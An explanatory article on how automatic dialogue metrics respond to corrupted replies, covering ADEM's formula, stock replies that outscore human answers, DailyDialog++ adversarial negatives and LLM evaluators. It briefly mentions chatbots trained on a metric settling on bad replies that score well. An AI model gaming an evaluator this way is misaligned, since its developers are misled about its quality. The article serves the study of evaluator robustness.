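# How automatic dialogue metrics handle corrupted replies: tests with errors, repetitions, dull answers and paraphrases

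## What a dialogue metric does and how a corruption test scores it

An automatic dialogue metric is a program that scores the quality of a chatbot's reply or of a whole conversation, in place of a human rater. To score a reply, it normally also uses the context, meaning the earlier turns of the conversation.

A corruption test evaluates the metric rather than the chatbot. The tester takes a good reply, usually written by a person, and damages it in a known way or replaces it with a worse one. A sound metric should give this corrupted reply a lower score. The tester can also reword the original reply without changing its meaning, in which case the score should hardly change. Because the tester knows what each change did, nobody has to rate the new replies by hand. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind on a dialogue metric in *Re-evaluating ADEM*. They made simple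 edits to replies and got counterintuitive scores from ADEM, which was trained on human ratings.

### Why programs score replies

According to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022), human raters understand a conversation as a whole and were still far more accurate than any program in 2022. But human rating is slow and expensive. Ratings of the same utterance can also differ significantly, and one person's ratings can change with their mood. A program costs little to run and can judge every version of a chatbot by the same standard.

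*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) describes how developers usually use a metric to choose a model's design and settings, and bring in human raters only for the final evaluation. A fault in the metric can therefore shape a chatbot long before anyone reads its conversations. The risk grows when developers train a chatbot to raise the metric's score, because training can settle on bad replies that score well, as happened in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022).

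Replies are hard to score because a conversation can continue in many ways, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. Someone who hears about a break-in may ask when it happened, whether anything is missing, or whether anyone is hurt, and all of these are good replies. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) uses this example to show what goes wrong when a metric has only one good reply to compare with.

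The metrics that dialogue researchers first borrowed from machine translation and summarisation make this kind of comparison. BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that a reply shares with a model answer, known as the reference. It divides each count by the number of runs of that length in the reply, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalises short replies. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, a single share of zero makes the whole score zero. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

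In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), one friend suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply rejects the idea: "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The chatbot's reply accepts it: "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Either reply would be acceptable, but they have no words in common, so the chatbot gets a BLEU score of 0.

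Liu and colleagues also compared the metrics with human ratings. On casual Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score correlated only weakly with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means the same order). On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a significant correlation. Reply length also affected the scores. Twitter replies close to the reference in length had an average one-word BLEU of 0.17, against 0.10 for replies that differed by more than about six words, though human raters scored the two groups almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

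Collecting several references for each context helps, but Mehri and colleagues think it isn't feasible to collect enough to cover the good replies. Scoring against a single reference can also favour a chatbot that keeps answering "I don't know", because such replies consist of common words.

### The kinds of metric

Yeh and colleagues write a metric as a function *f*(*c*, *r*, *g*) = *s*, where *c* is the context, *r* the reply, *g* the reference and *s* the score. A reference-based metric compares the reply with the reference. BLEU matches their words directly, while BERTScore matches them through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word as it occurs in its sentence, so that "film" and "movie" count as close. A reference-free metric computes the score from the context and the reply alone. FED, for example, uses a language model to work out how probable certain follow-up remarks,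 written in advance by its designers, would be after the reply.

Trained metrics learn their scoring from examples. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) introduced ADEM, which learned to predict human ratings. DialogRPT learned from user feedback on Reddit, such as votes and the number of replies to a comment. Many other trained metrics need no feedback. Their designers take the real reply as a good example and a reply from some other conversation as a bad one (a random negative), and train a neural network to score the real one higher. These examples are easy to collect, but a reply from another conversation is usually off topic, so the network can learn to detect that while learning little about other faults. Some trained metrics, such as ADEM, also use a reference, while others, such as DialogRPT, are reference-free.

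An LLM evaluator is a large language model that a researcher prompts to score replies or dialogues. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, describe two ways to get a score from one. The researcher can ask for a rating from 1 to 5, or ask a yes-or-no question about the reply and use the probability of the answer "Yes". The 1-to-5 rating can be refined by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 3, the weighted rating is 3.6, where a direct rating would normally be 4. Because weighted ratings can fall between whole numbers, two replies tie less often.

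Corruption tests often take their original replies from existing collections of conversations, and three of these collections recur. DailyDialog contains written conversations about daily life. In PersonaChat, each speaker has an assigned persona and tries to get to know the other. In Topical-Chat, two people have a conversation based on a set of interesting facts.

### Human correlation

Researchers usually test a metric by collecting human ratings for a few hundred replies, running the metric on the same replies, and correlating the two lists of scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only how the two lists rank the replies. Both run from −1 to 1, with values near 0 when the scores and ratings are barely related. The numbers don't have to match, so a metric that scores every reply two points below its human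 rating can still have a perfect correlation.

Scores from LLM evaluators now sometimes correlate very highly with human ratings. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversation among several people, scores from Gemma-4-31B had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.84 with human ratings on every group of qualities. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also reports very high correlations. But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the correlations for Claude Opus 4.5 were only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, after extensive work on the prompt.

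Some of this spread has more to do with the sample than with the evaluator. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support chatbots, one LLM evaluator had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with human ratings for one version of a chatbot and 0.20 for another. The paper puts the low figure down to a ceiling effect: people rated nearly everything highly, which left little variation for the evaluator to follow. The evaluator gave exactly the human rating in 86.7% of cases for the version with the *lower* correlation, and in 70% for the other. (The check covered only 30 dialogues, so none of these figures is very precise.)

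Older metrics show the same dependence on the sample. Yeh and colleagues ran the trained metric USR on several sets of rated replies to DailyDialog contexts. Its Spearman correlation was 0.64 on one set and 0.06 on another. The first set mixed human-written replies with those of a simple neural chatbot, while the replies in the second came from stronger systems. This may explain the gap, since it is easier to tell a human reply from a garbled one than to rank two competent replies. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) demonstrates the dependence more directly. Its test data included the human-written replies that also served as references. When the researchers removed these, the correlations of the reference-based metrics fell sharply, because the metrics had been good at picking out the reference but poor at telling good chatbot replies from bad ones.

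A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on who the raters are, and it means little if the reader doesn't know who they were. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an LLM evaluator score 1,600 news summaries. The scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings correlated quite well with one another (about 0.62), so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The gap may well be smaller elsewhere, because the study used summaries rather than dialogues and the experts saw each other's first-round scores before settling on their own.

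A metric can also be much better at ranking chatbots than at scoring single conversations, because averaging over many replies partly cancels its errors. FlowScore, another metric in Yeh and colleagues' comparison, had a Spearman correlation with human ratings in one dataset of 0.14 for individual dialogues and 0.90 when scores were averaged for each chatbot. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with coding agents, an LLM evaluator agreed only moderately with people on the coherence of a dialogue, but it ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people did 84.3% of the time.

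A high correlation with human ratings does not guarantee that a metric handles every kind of bad reply. Suppose that a faulty metric adds a point for every repeated phrase. If no reply in the sample repeats itself, the fault changes neither the metric's scores nor its correlation. It appears only when the sample includes repetitive replies, which a corruption test adds. Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, built their test suite partly for this reason, arguing that a single figure such as human correlation cannot capture how unevenly a metric deals with different faults. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, found that direct and weighted ratings from GPT-4 had similar correlations with human ratings but gave different results on corrupted replies,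 because direct ratings produced more ties.

### One reply, changed six ways

In this example, Lena asks Ben whether he is still viewing the flat on Thursday. Ben says yes, his sister Priya is driving him, and there is room in the car for one more. Lena asks whether he would like her to come. He answers, "Yes please, Priya has a spare seat and I'd like your opinion." This is the original reply, and the table shows six changes a tester might make to it. The last column gives the share of words in the new reply that also occur in the original, counting a repeated word at most as many times as it appears in the original. This share is the one-word part of BLEU, with the original reply as the reference.

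| Change | New reply | The score should | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Yes please, Priya has a spare seat seat seat and I'd like your opinion opinion. | fall | 80% |
| Dull answer | I don't know what to say to that. | fall | 0% |
| Wrong name | Yes please, Marcus has a spare seat and I'd like your opinion. | fall | 92% |
| Contradiction | Yes please, Priya has no spare seat and I'd like your opinion. | fall | 92% |
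| Paraphrase | Please do. There's room in my sister's car, and it would help to hear what you think. | stay about the same | 12% |
| Synonym | Yes please, Priya has a free seat and I'd like your opinion. | not rise | 92% |

Word overlap scores the paraphrase almost as low as the dull answer and far below the reply with the wrong driver. A reference-free metric avoids this problem, but it has to connect the reply with the context. "Marcus" is a mistake only because Ben has already said that Priya is driving. Without that remark, the altered reply would be fine and its score should not change.

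Khalid and Lee use the three expectations in the table. Most of their corruptions make the reply worse, so the score should fall. A natural paraphrase preserves the meaning, as does replacing a reference such as "she" with another expression for the same person, so the score should stay about the same. A synonym may sound a little off or fit just as well as the original word, so the only requirement is that the altered reply score no higher than the original. Khalid and Lee's error rate is the share of cases in which a metric violates the relevant expectation.

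A tester needs to check more than one of these expectations. A metric that gave every reply a 3 would pass every test that requires the score to stay the same or not to rise, but fail every test that requires a drop. A metric whose scores dropped sharply after any change of wording would detect many corruptions, but it would also give every good paraphrase a lower score.

### How the counting rule changes the result

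Suppose an LLM evaluator rates five original replies and their corrupted versions on a scale from 1 to 5. The pairs of scores, with the original first, are (4, 4), (4, 3), (3, 3), (5, 2) and (3, 4). There are several reasonable ways to summarize them.

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Original scores strictly higher | 40% |
| Corruption succeeds, if a tie counts as success | 60% |
| Corruption succeeds, if a tie does not count | 20% |
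| Mean score, original and corrupted | 3.8 and 3.2 |
| Score falls by more than 1 point | 20% |
| Score moves by more than 0.5 either way | 60% |

The last row applies if the change was supposed to preserve the meaning. The pair (4, 3) would then be an error and the ties would be correct, the reverse of how they count when the score should fall.

The fall in the mean comes entirely from the pair (5, 2). Without it, both means are 3.5. Vasselli and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the scores case by case. Their attack success rate is the share of cases in which the metric fails to score the original reply higher, so a tie counts against the metric. In the example, this rate is 60%. Weighted ratings would probably break the two ties, and the rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on which way they broke. An evaluator can therefore improve its result substantially without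 changing any rating by more than a fraction of a point.

Zhang and colleagues' robustness ratio is the share of cases in which the score drops by more than a set threshold, so a high ratio is good, unlike a high error rate or attack success rate. With a threshold of 1 point, the example gives 20%, since the drop from 4 to 3 is exactly 1 and does not count. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives 40%. How strict a threshold is also depends on the metric's scale. One point is a quarter of the range from 1 to 5, and a metric that scores from 0 to 1 can never drop by more than 1 point.

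Khalid and Lee calculate the threshold from the metric's scores for human conversations. It is the smallest change from the mean that would be significant at the 5% level in a t-test, and smaller differences count as ties. This adapts to any scale, but a t-test is for detecting a shift in an average, and with many conversations even a tiny shift is significant. With 100 conversations, a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough in a simple test of this kind. A difference that size between two single replies may not mean much.

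An evaluator that picked each rating at random from 1 to 5 would score the original higher than the corrupted reply in 40% of cases, lower in 40% and the same in 20%. The evaluator in the example also scores the original higher in 40% of cases, which is no better than chance. But it scores the corrupted reply higher in only 20% of cases, half as often as chance would.

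## ADEM: a trained metric given scrambled, shortened and stock replies

ADEM, the metric from *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, scores a reply from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the context and a reference reply. Its designers trained it on Twitter replies that crowdworkers had rated for overall quality. On 616 replies not used in training, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, compared with 0.15 for the best word-overlap metric. When the designers averaged the scores for each source of replies (three programs and a group of people), the correlation rose to 0.95, but from only four data points.

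Sai and colleagues then edited good replies in ten ways, most of them crude, and found that ADEM's average score hardly moved.

### How ADEM computes a score

A neural network, the encoder, turns the context, the reply and the reference into three vectors, each a list of 50 numbers. ADEM's designers had trained the encoder earlier, as part of a chatbot that predicts the next turn of a conversation. With *c* for the context's vector, *r* for the reply's and *g* for the reference's, the formula is:

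*score* = (*c*ᵀ*Mr* + *g*ᵀ*Nr* − *α*) / *β*

*M* and *N* are matrices, which here are tables of 50 by 50 numbers. Multiplying *r* by *M* gives a new list of 50 numbers, each a weighted mix of the old ones. The term *c*ᵀ*Mr* multiplies this list by *c*, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the transformed reply vector points the same way as the context vector. The term *g*ᵀ*Nr* measures the match between the reply and the reference in the same way. The constant *β* sets the scale and *α* shifts the result. The designers chose both so that scores would start out between 1 and 5.

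Before training, *M* and *N* leave *r* unchanged, so ADEM adds the reply's similarity to the context and its similarity to the reference. These starting scores had a correlation of about zero with human ratings. Training adjusts the 5,000 numbers in *M* and *N* to reduce the squared difference between score and rating over 2,872 replies, with a penalty for large values. Training doesn't change the encoder, so the human ratings don't affect which replies get similar vectors.

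### The edits and the scores

Sai and colleagues took their original replies from Microsoft's (2015) collection of 4,232 three-turn Twitter conversations. Every reply had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5. ADEM received the original reply as its reference, so an unedited reply matched the reference word for word. Even so, ADEM gave the originals a mean score of only 2.75.

The table shows ADEM's mean score for each version, how often that version scored higher than the original, and the mean human rating where Sai and colleagues collected one, based on 150 replies for each edit.

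| Reply | Mean ADEM score | Beat the original | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – | 4 or more |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% | 4.83 |
| 25 very common words removed | 2.80 | 60% | 4.6 |
| Longer list of common words removed | 2.69 | 38% | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 57% | 2.78 |
| Named entities removed | 2.74 | 11% | – |
| Most words replaced with synonyms | 2.83 | 68% | – |
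| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% | – |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 49% | – |
| Only nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% | – |
| Random words repeated | 2.70 | 38% | – |
| Context repeated as the reply | 3.03 | – | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% | – |

For jumbled words, reversed order and bare nouns, the share is close to the 50% expected by chance. Reversing a reply does change its score, so Sai and colleagues' conclusion that ADEM ignores syntax isn't quite right. The correlation between the scores of original and reversed replies was only 0.52. But scores rise about as often as they fall, and the changes are hardly bigger than those from deleting punctuation, where the correlation was 0.55. For example, the reply "will it rain tonight?" scored 2.22, and the same words in reverse, with the question mark in front, scored 2.7.

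Repetition lowered ADEM's mean score by just 0.05, even though Sai and colleagues repeated half as many words as the reply contained. ADEM looks better on another measure, since the damaged reply scored higher than the original in only 38% of cases. Sai and colleagues also treat the high correlation between the scores before and after this edit (0.91) as a sign of failure, but it is weak evidence either way, because subtracting a fixed penalty from every score would leave the correlation at 1.

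The figure for named entities, such as the names of people and places, is probably low because many tweets contain no names. The edit would have left those tweets unchanged, and an unchanged reply cannot score higher than the original.

Replies that copied the context scored higher on average than replies that answered it. ADEM's formula rewards resemblance to the context and has no term that penalises copying. ADEM does not favour stock replies as a class. "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaged 2.65 and "I will do" averaged 2.69, both a little below the originals. But one stock reply beats a good human answer 87% of the time, which is enough to make the metric unsuitable as a training target.

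### Which edits did any harm

When ADEM scores an edited reply above the original, this counts against the metric only if the edit made the reply worse. Human ratings show whether it did for some rows of the table. Replies without punctuation were still excellent, with a human rating of 4.83, so a sound metric should have barely changed their scores. ADEM's mean score rose by only 0.10, but the figures imply that the change for single replies had a standard deviation of about 0.3, nearly as large as the spread of the original scores (0.34). Removing punctuation could therefore considerably change how ADEM ranks the replies.

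Human ratings fell to 4.6 when Sai and colleagues removed the 25 most common words and to 4.2 when they used the longer list. These losses are mild, so ADEM's scores should have dropped slightly. Its mean score rose with the short list and fell with the long one. The size of the drops in human ratings is somewhat uncertain because Sai and colleagues don't report how the same people rated the original replies.

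Sai and colleagues had expected replies reduced to their nouns, pronouns and verbs to keep their core meaning, but dropped that expectation when human raters gave them a mean score of 2.78. ADEM's mean was 2.80, but this close match is weak evidence of good judgement because ADEM gives nearly every reply about 2.75. It scored the reduced reply higher than the original in 57% of cases.

Nobody rated the synonym replacements, so the 68% is hard to interpret. Sai and colleagues took each synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, and assumed that the meaning stayed the same. A word can have several senses, so replacing most of the words in a tweet this way may well produce some odd sentences. No ratings are needed to show that jumbled and reversed replies are worse, at least when they are more than a few words long.

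### A preference for short replies

Some of the pattern in the table may come from length. On ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reassess their own papers, ADEM co-designer Ryan Lowe describes a student's test of the metric on 84 handmade replies. Short replies had a mean score of 3.5 whether or not they were relevant. Long replies averaged 3.1 when relevant and 2.7 when irrelevant. Lowe traces the preference for short replies to the training data. The crowdworkers who wrote the human replies had low pay and no reason to write more than the minimum, so good replies in the data tended to be short. The designers rebalanced the data to correct for this, but probably didn't fully succeed.

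If ADEM tends to score short replies higher, that would help to explain why deleting punctuation raised scores and repeating words lowered them. The extra words, rather than the repetition itself, may have lowered the scores. But length can't explain every result, because removing the longer list of common words shortened the replies further and lowered their scores, while substituting synonyms raised scores without shortening the replies much.

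Lowe also discloses an experiment that the 2017 paper left out. On an earlier set of rated Twitter replies, ADEM's scores had no correlation with the human ratings. ADEM could therefore have scored Microsoft's good replies low partly because the data was new to it, apart from any weakness against edits. Lowe accepts the criticism from Sai and colleagues, and in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives* recalls telling other researchers, "I wouldn't actually use it to evaluate dialogue systems yet."

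### Why the scores bunch together

ADEM's scores for the original replies had a standard deviation of 0.34, and about 72% of them were within 0.34 of 2.75. People had rated all these replies highly, so a narrow spread is reasonable, but the scores are too low. The damaged replies' scores also have nearly the same mean and spread as the originals'.

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* had already reported that ADEM's scores were too cautious and suggested a cause, the squared error used in training. If a reply is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, given the information a metric has, a score of 3 is always off by 2, for a squared error of 4. A score of 5 is right half the time and off by 4 otherwise, for an average squared error of 8. A metric with little information therefore does best by staying near the average human rating, which was about 2.7 in ADEM's test data. (ADEM's mean score on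 that data was only about 2.0, so the close match with 2.75 may be luck.) *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) trained ADEM further with more extreme targets, 5 for good replies and 1 for random negatives, but the scores still lay close to the middle of the scale.

Sai and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how tightly the reply vectors cluster. They measure this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector in a set and the set's mean. Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are widely scattered. *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar, 2018) introduced the measure for models that represent facts, such as who is mayor of which city, as relations between vectors. Conicity was high in models that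 multiply the vectors to score a fact and low in models that add them. ADEM's formula also multiplies vectors, and its vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies had a conicity of 0.59.

The comparison is shaky. The vectors that Chandrahas and colleagues studied formed while the model was learning to score facts, but ADEM's encoder was finished before the formula was added, so the formula can't have pushed the vectors together. A conicity of 0.59 is also not especially tight, as it corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees from the mean. The 2020 paper reports the same value for good replies and random negatives together in its own metric, DEB, and describes the two kinds as well separated, though it computed the figure over small sets for one context at a time, so the values are not strictly comparable. Vectors can evidently lie in a narrow cone and still carry plenty of information, since *Rotate2Think*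 (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2026) found an average conicity of about 0.93 in current language models that solve hard mathematics problems.

ADEM's formula also allows any spread of scores for a given set of vectors. Doubling every number in *M* and *N*, and adjusting *α* to keep the mean the same, would double the standard deviation without changing the vectors. Cautious training on weak information is a better explanation for the spread of ADEM's scores.

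### What follows from a linear score

The formula does have a real limitation, which Sai and colleagues derive by holding the context and the reference fixed. The score then depends on the reply's vector alone:

*s* = *a*ᵀ*r* − *b*, where *a* = (*M*ᵀ*c* + *N*ᵀ*g*) / *β* and *b* = *α* / *β*

Take two replies with vectors *r*₁ and *r*₂, scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a distance *d* between them. Now move from *r*₁ towards *r*₂ by a distance Δ. The score at the new point is:

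*s*ₙ = *a*ᵀ(*r*₁ + (Δ/*d*)(*r*₂ − *r*₁)) − *b* = *s*₁ + (Δ/*d*)(*s*₂ − *s*₁)

The paper's equation 10 mistakenly subtracts *b* again at the end. The score *s*₁ already includes that subtraction, and the two *b*'s cancel in *s*₂ − *s*₁. Without the extra term, the equation correctly gives *s*₂ at Δ = *d*, where the new point is *r*₂.

If the two replies score 4 and 4.5, every point on the line between their vectors scores between 4 and 4.5. If the encoder places a bad reply between two good ones, ADEM will also score it highly. Sai and colleagues extend this to any linear combination of the two vectors, but points beyond either end of the line can score much higher or lower. They give no example of a bad reply between two good ones, so it is unknown how often this happens.

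They then argue that the formula rewards placing vectors close together, since a smaller *d* makes Δ/*d* larger. But in a linear formula *s*₂ − *s*₁ shrinks in proportion to *d*, so the two effects cancel and the derivation doesn't explain the clustering.

A linear score also has no peak, so it keeps rising as the reply's vector moves in the direction of *a*, whether or not the replies there make sense. Sai and colleagues searched 470,000 Twitter replies for the one that ADEM scored highest in each context. ADEM gave these replies a mean score of 3.93, while people gave them a mean of 1.9. In one context, the speaker was getting over a cold, and ADEM's top choice was a reply offering an autographed copy of something. It scored 3.9 from ADEM and 1 from people. The original reply, which wished the speaker well, scored 2.9 from ADEM and 5 from people.

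### Metrics with other formulas

Sai and colleagues suggest that a non-linear metric might do better, but it matters where the non-linearity comes in. DialogRPT, introduced by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, also has a linear last step. One layer turns the final vector into a single number, which a fixed curve maps to a score between 0 and 1, so any point between two high-scoring final vectors still scores high. But DialogRPT reads the context and the reply together, and its training adjusts the whole network along with the last layer. It can therefore learn to keep bad replies out of that region, which ADEM could not do because its encoder was fixed.

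DEB gives some evidence that this kind of training works. After further training on labelled replies, the conicity of good replies and random negatives together fell from 0.59 to 0.37, while good replies alone stayed tightly clustered (0.89 before, 0.86 after). The linearity argument is therefore a serious objection to ADEM but a much weaker one to metrics that train their encoder. These metrics may still fail on kinds of bad replies missing from their training data.

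The edits are easier to apply to other metrics than the algebra is, because a tester needs only the scores. The 2020 paper tried several of the edits on four later metrics, and Vasselli and colleagues tested newer evaluators with stock replies and repeated context.

LLM evaluators don't use ADEM's formula, but their scores can also bunch together. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies, some of them on dialogue quality, in which LLM evaluators avoided both ends of the scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), by contrast, an LLM evaluator gave the maximum score on a five-point scale in 78.9% of evaluations, which makes real differences between replies hard to detect. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared ratings for pairs of replies in which GPT-4 had preferred one. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred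 reply strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. Ties were frequent.

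## DailyDialog++: irrelevant replies written to reuse words from the conversation

Jumbling or reversing the words of a reply spoils its grammar, so a metric can detect the damage from the reply alone. A fluent reply that stays on the subject but fails to answer is harder to detect. DailyDialog++, the dataset introduced in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, contains about 57,000 such replies, all written by people. Metrics that could distinguish good replies from randomly chosen irrelevant ones did much worse on these.

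### How people wrote the replies

The DailyDialog++ team, which included two people who had also tested ADEM, started from the 13,000 conversations in DailyDialog. They removed near-duplicates and cut the longer conversations into pieces, which gave them 19,071 contexts. Annotators then wrote five new good replies for each context. Each reply had to be at least eight to ten words long and could not be a stock answer such as "Okay". Other annotators checked the replies.

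For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five irrelevant replies. They used words from the context or related words, such as synonyms, antonyms or words that often occur nearby ("flexibility" for "acrobatics"). Two other annotators checked each reply and removed or rewrote any that could pass as an answer, and then another person made a final check. These written negatives share words or ideas with the context, which random negatives usually don't.

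In one context, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute and calls it a piece of cake. The other speaker thinks this is impossible. The first asks, "You mean 30 push-ups?" and the other says, "Yeah!" Two of the good replies are "Watch me do it" and "Start your timer, here we go." Neither repeats anything from the context except small words like "do" and "it".

The written negatives borrow heavily from the context. "Push up the window and look out for a minute" reuses three words but changes the meaning of "push up". "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" takes the idiom literally, and "I have enough time for my treadmill exercises" borrows the theme of exercise. A metric based on shared words would prefer the reply about the window to the one about the timer. The hardest of the five to rule out is "Are you asking me to do 40 squats?", which gets both the exercise and the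 number wrong but might pass as a joke.

### Why random negatives teach topic matching

For the push-ups conversation, random negatives might be about a bank loan or a hotel room. A metric can learn to reject them by their subject, without checking whether they answer the last turn. Such a metric would accept the treadmill reply.

This matters because chatbot replies are seldom as far off topic as random negatives. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) examined bad replies from chatbots and DailyDialog++ that were close to the context in subject, and sorted their faults into seven types, few of which topic matching catches. Some replies get a person or a time wrong, such as answering a question about next Monday with what happened yesterday. Others contradict the context, or would make sense only from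 the other speaker, as when a job applicant who is asked what salary they expect offers to pay extra for overtime. The remaining types are replies that don't follow from the last turn, replies with the wrong tone or purpose ("Ok, great work" to someone who can't find the paper clips), and replies with bad grammar or repetition.

A second fault of random negatives is that some of them happen to be good replies. People checked 500 of the random negatives in DailyDialog++ and found that 95% were irrelevant. If the other 5% were acceptable, a perfect metric would have an accuracy of about 97.5% on a test with equal numbers of good replies and random negatives.

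Researchers still train metrics with random negatives. In an experiment on artificial conversations, *PMIScore* (2026), which introduces a metric for how engaging a dialogue is, pairs each true reply with four mismatched replies from the same dataset.

### How far accuracy fell

To see whether more training data would help, the DailyDialog++ team built a metric called DEB. It starts from BERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden words in text. The team trained it further on more than 650 million Reddit exchanges, each paired with a random negative, and then on DailyDialog++, again with random negatives. DEB is reference-free and gives the probability that a reply is a valid next turn. The team counted a reply as accepted if its probability was above 0.5.

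The test gives a metric five good replies and five negatives for each context and counts how many it classifies correctly, so guessing would score 50%. DEB scored 88.3% with random negatives and 66.8% with negatives written to reuse words from the conversation. BERT+DNN, an earlier metric that adds a small trained network to BERT's fixed vectors, fell from 74.7% to 60.1%. Untrained reference-based metrics were weaker even on random negatives, where the best of them, one-word BLEU with four references, scored 70.4%.

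DEB accepted about 11% of the random negatives and 54% of the negatives written to reuse words from the conversation. These rates are inferred from its accuracy on each test, given that half the replies are good and DEB accepted 87.9% of the good ones. BERT+DNN accepted about 73% of the written negatives.

Training on the huge Reddit collection did little to fix this weakness. It raised BERT's score from 72.7% to 84.2% with random negatives, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% with written ones. This would make sense if the Reddit training mainly improved topic matching, since its bad examples were all random.

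The team also repeated most of the edits from the ADEM test. DEB accepted 87.9% of good replies when they were intact, 69.3% after jumbling and 60.0% after reversal, so it reacts to word order but still accepts most of the nonsense. These shares miss some drops in score, since a reply that falls from 0.99 to 0.6 is still accepted. BERT+DNN accepted none of the replies reduced to nouns, but it accepted 80.4% of the reversed ones because it combines the word vectors by taking the largest value at each position and has no separate way to track word order.

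People rated 400 replies produced by two of the milder edits, removing common words and substituting synonyms. DEB's scores had a Pearson correlation with these ratings of 0.58 for word removal and 0.68 for synonyms, while BERT+DNN's correlations were almost zero. The synonym edit must therefore have harmed some replies more than others, contrary to the ADEM study's assumption.

### Training on the written negatives

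An obvious fix is to add written negatives to the training data. DailyDialog++ trained five metrics on random negatives, on written ones and on both. In each table cell, the first figure is accuracy with random negatives and the second is accuracy with written ones. RUBER and RUBER-Large use an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. BERT regressor is a reference-based metric.

| Metric | Trained on random | Trained on written | Trained on both |
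|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 73.4 / 67.6 | 69.9 / 75.9 | 72.8 / 74.6 |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7 / 60.1 | 60.5 / 87.7 | 73.9 / 86.6 |
| RUBER | 78.2 / 65.0 | 70.8 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 83.9 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4 / 68.9 | 64.0 / 90.5 | 79.9 / 86.5 |
| DEB | 88.3 / 66.8 | 86.2 / 82.0 | 88.7 / 92.7 |

When trained on both random and written negatives, DEB improved by 26 points on the written ones and lost nothing on the random ones. RUBER-Large gained nearly 18 points on the written negatives and lost about two on the random ones.

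The results in the middle column are more troubling. After training only on written negatives, BERT+DNN and RUBER-Large rejected them very well but failed on random negatives, which ought to be easy. A metric that had learned what makes a reply fit its context would easily reject a remark about a hotel room in an argument about push-ups. Because every bad example in their training reused words from the context, these two had probably learned something close to the old shortcut in reverse, treating reused words as a sign of a bad reply. Random negatives reuse few words from the context, so they would look good.

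DEB mostly avoided this problem, perhaps because it had already learned to reject random replies during its training on Reddit. That can't be the whole explanation, since RUBER-Large was also trained on Reddit, though on a much smaller sample of 20 million contexts.

The team then gradually added written negatives to DEB's training. Without any, DEB rejected 45.6% of the written negatives in the test. After training that included about 500 written negatives from 100 contexts, it rejected 70.9%. This quick gain suggests that DEB already had much of the necessary information but that its earlier training hadn't required it to use it. DEB could also have learned to recognize a habit of the people who wrote the negatives, since that would take few examples too.

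### Understanding or familiarity

The written negatives are longer than the good replies, averaging 13.8 words against 10.1. A metric would therefore beat chance on this test by rejecting long replies, even if it had learned nothing about conversation. Scoring replies by length alone would show how much of the improvement length could account for.

The 92.7% is also hard to read as understanding because the same annotators, following the same instructions, wrote the negatives for both training and testing. Gupta and colleagues trained a BERT metric in several ways, always including some random negatives, and averaged five runs of each. The version trained with written negatives reached 91.2% on the written negatives in the test, against 77.8% for the version trained with random negatives alone. They call this result unsurprising because the training and test data came from the same process.

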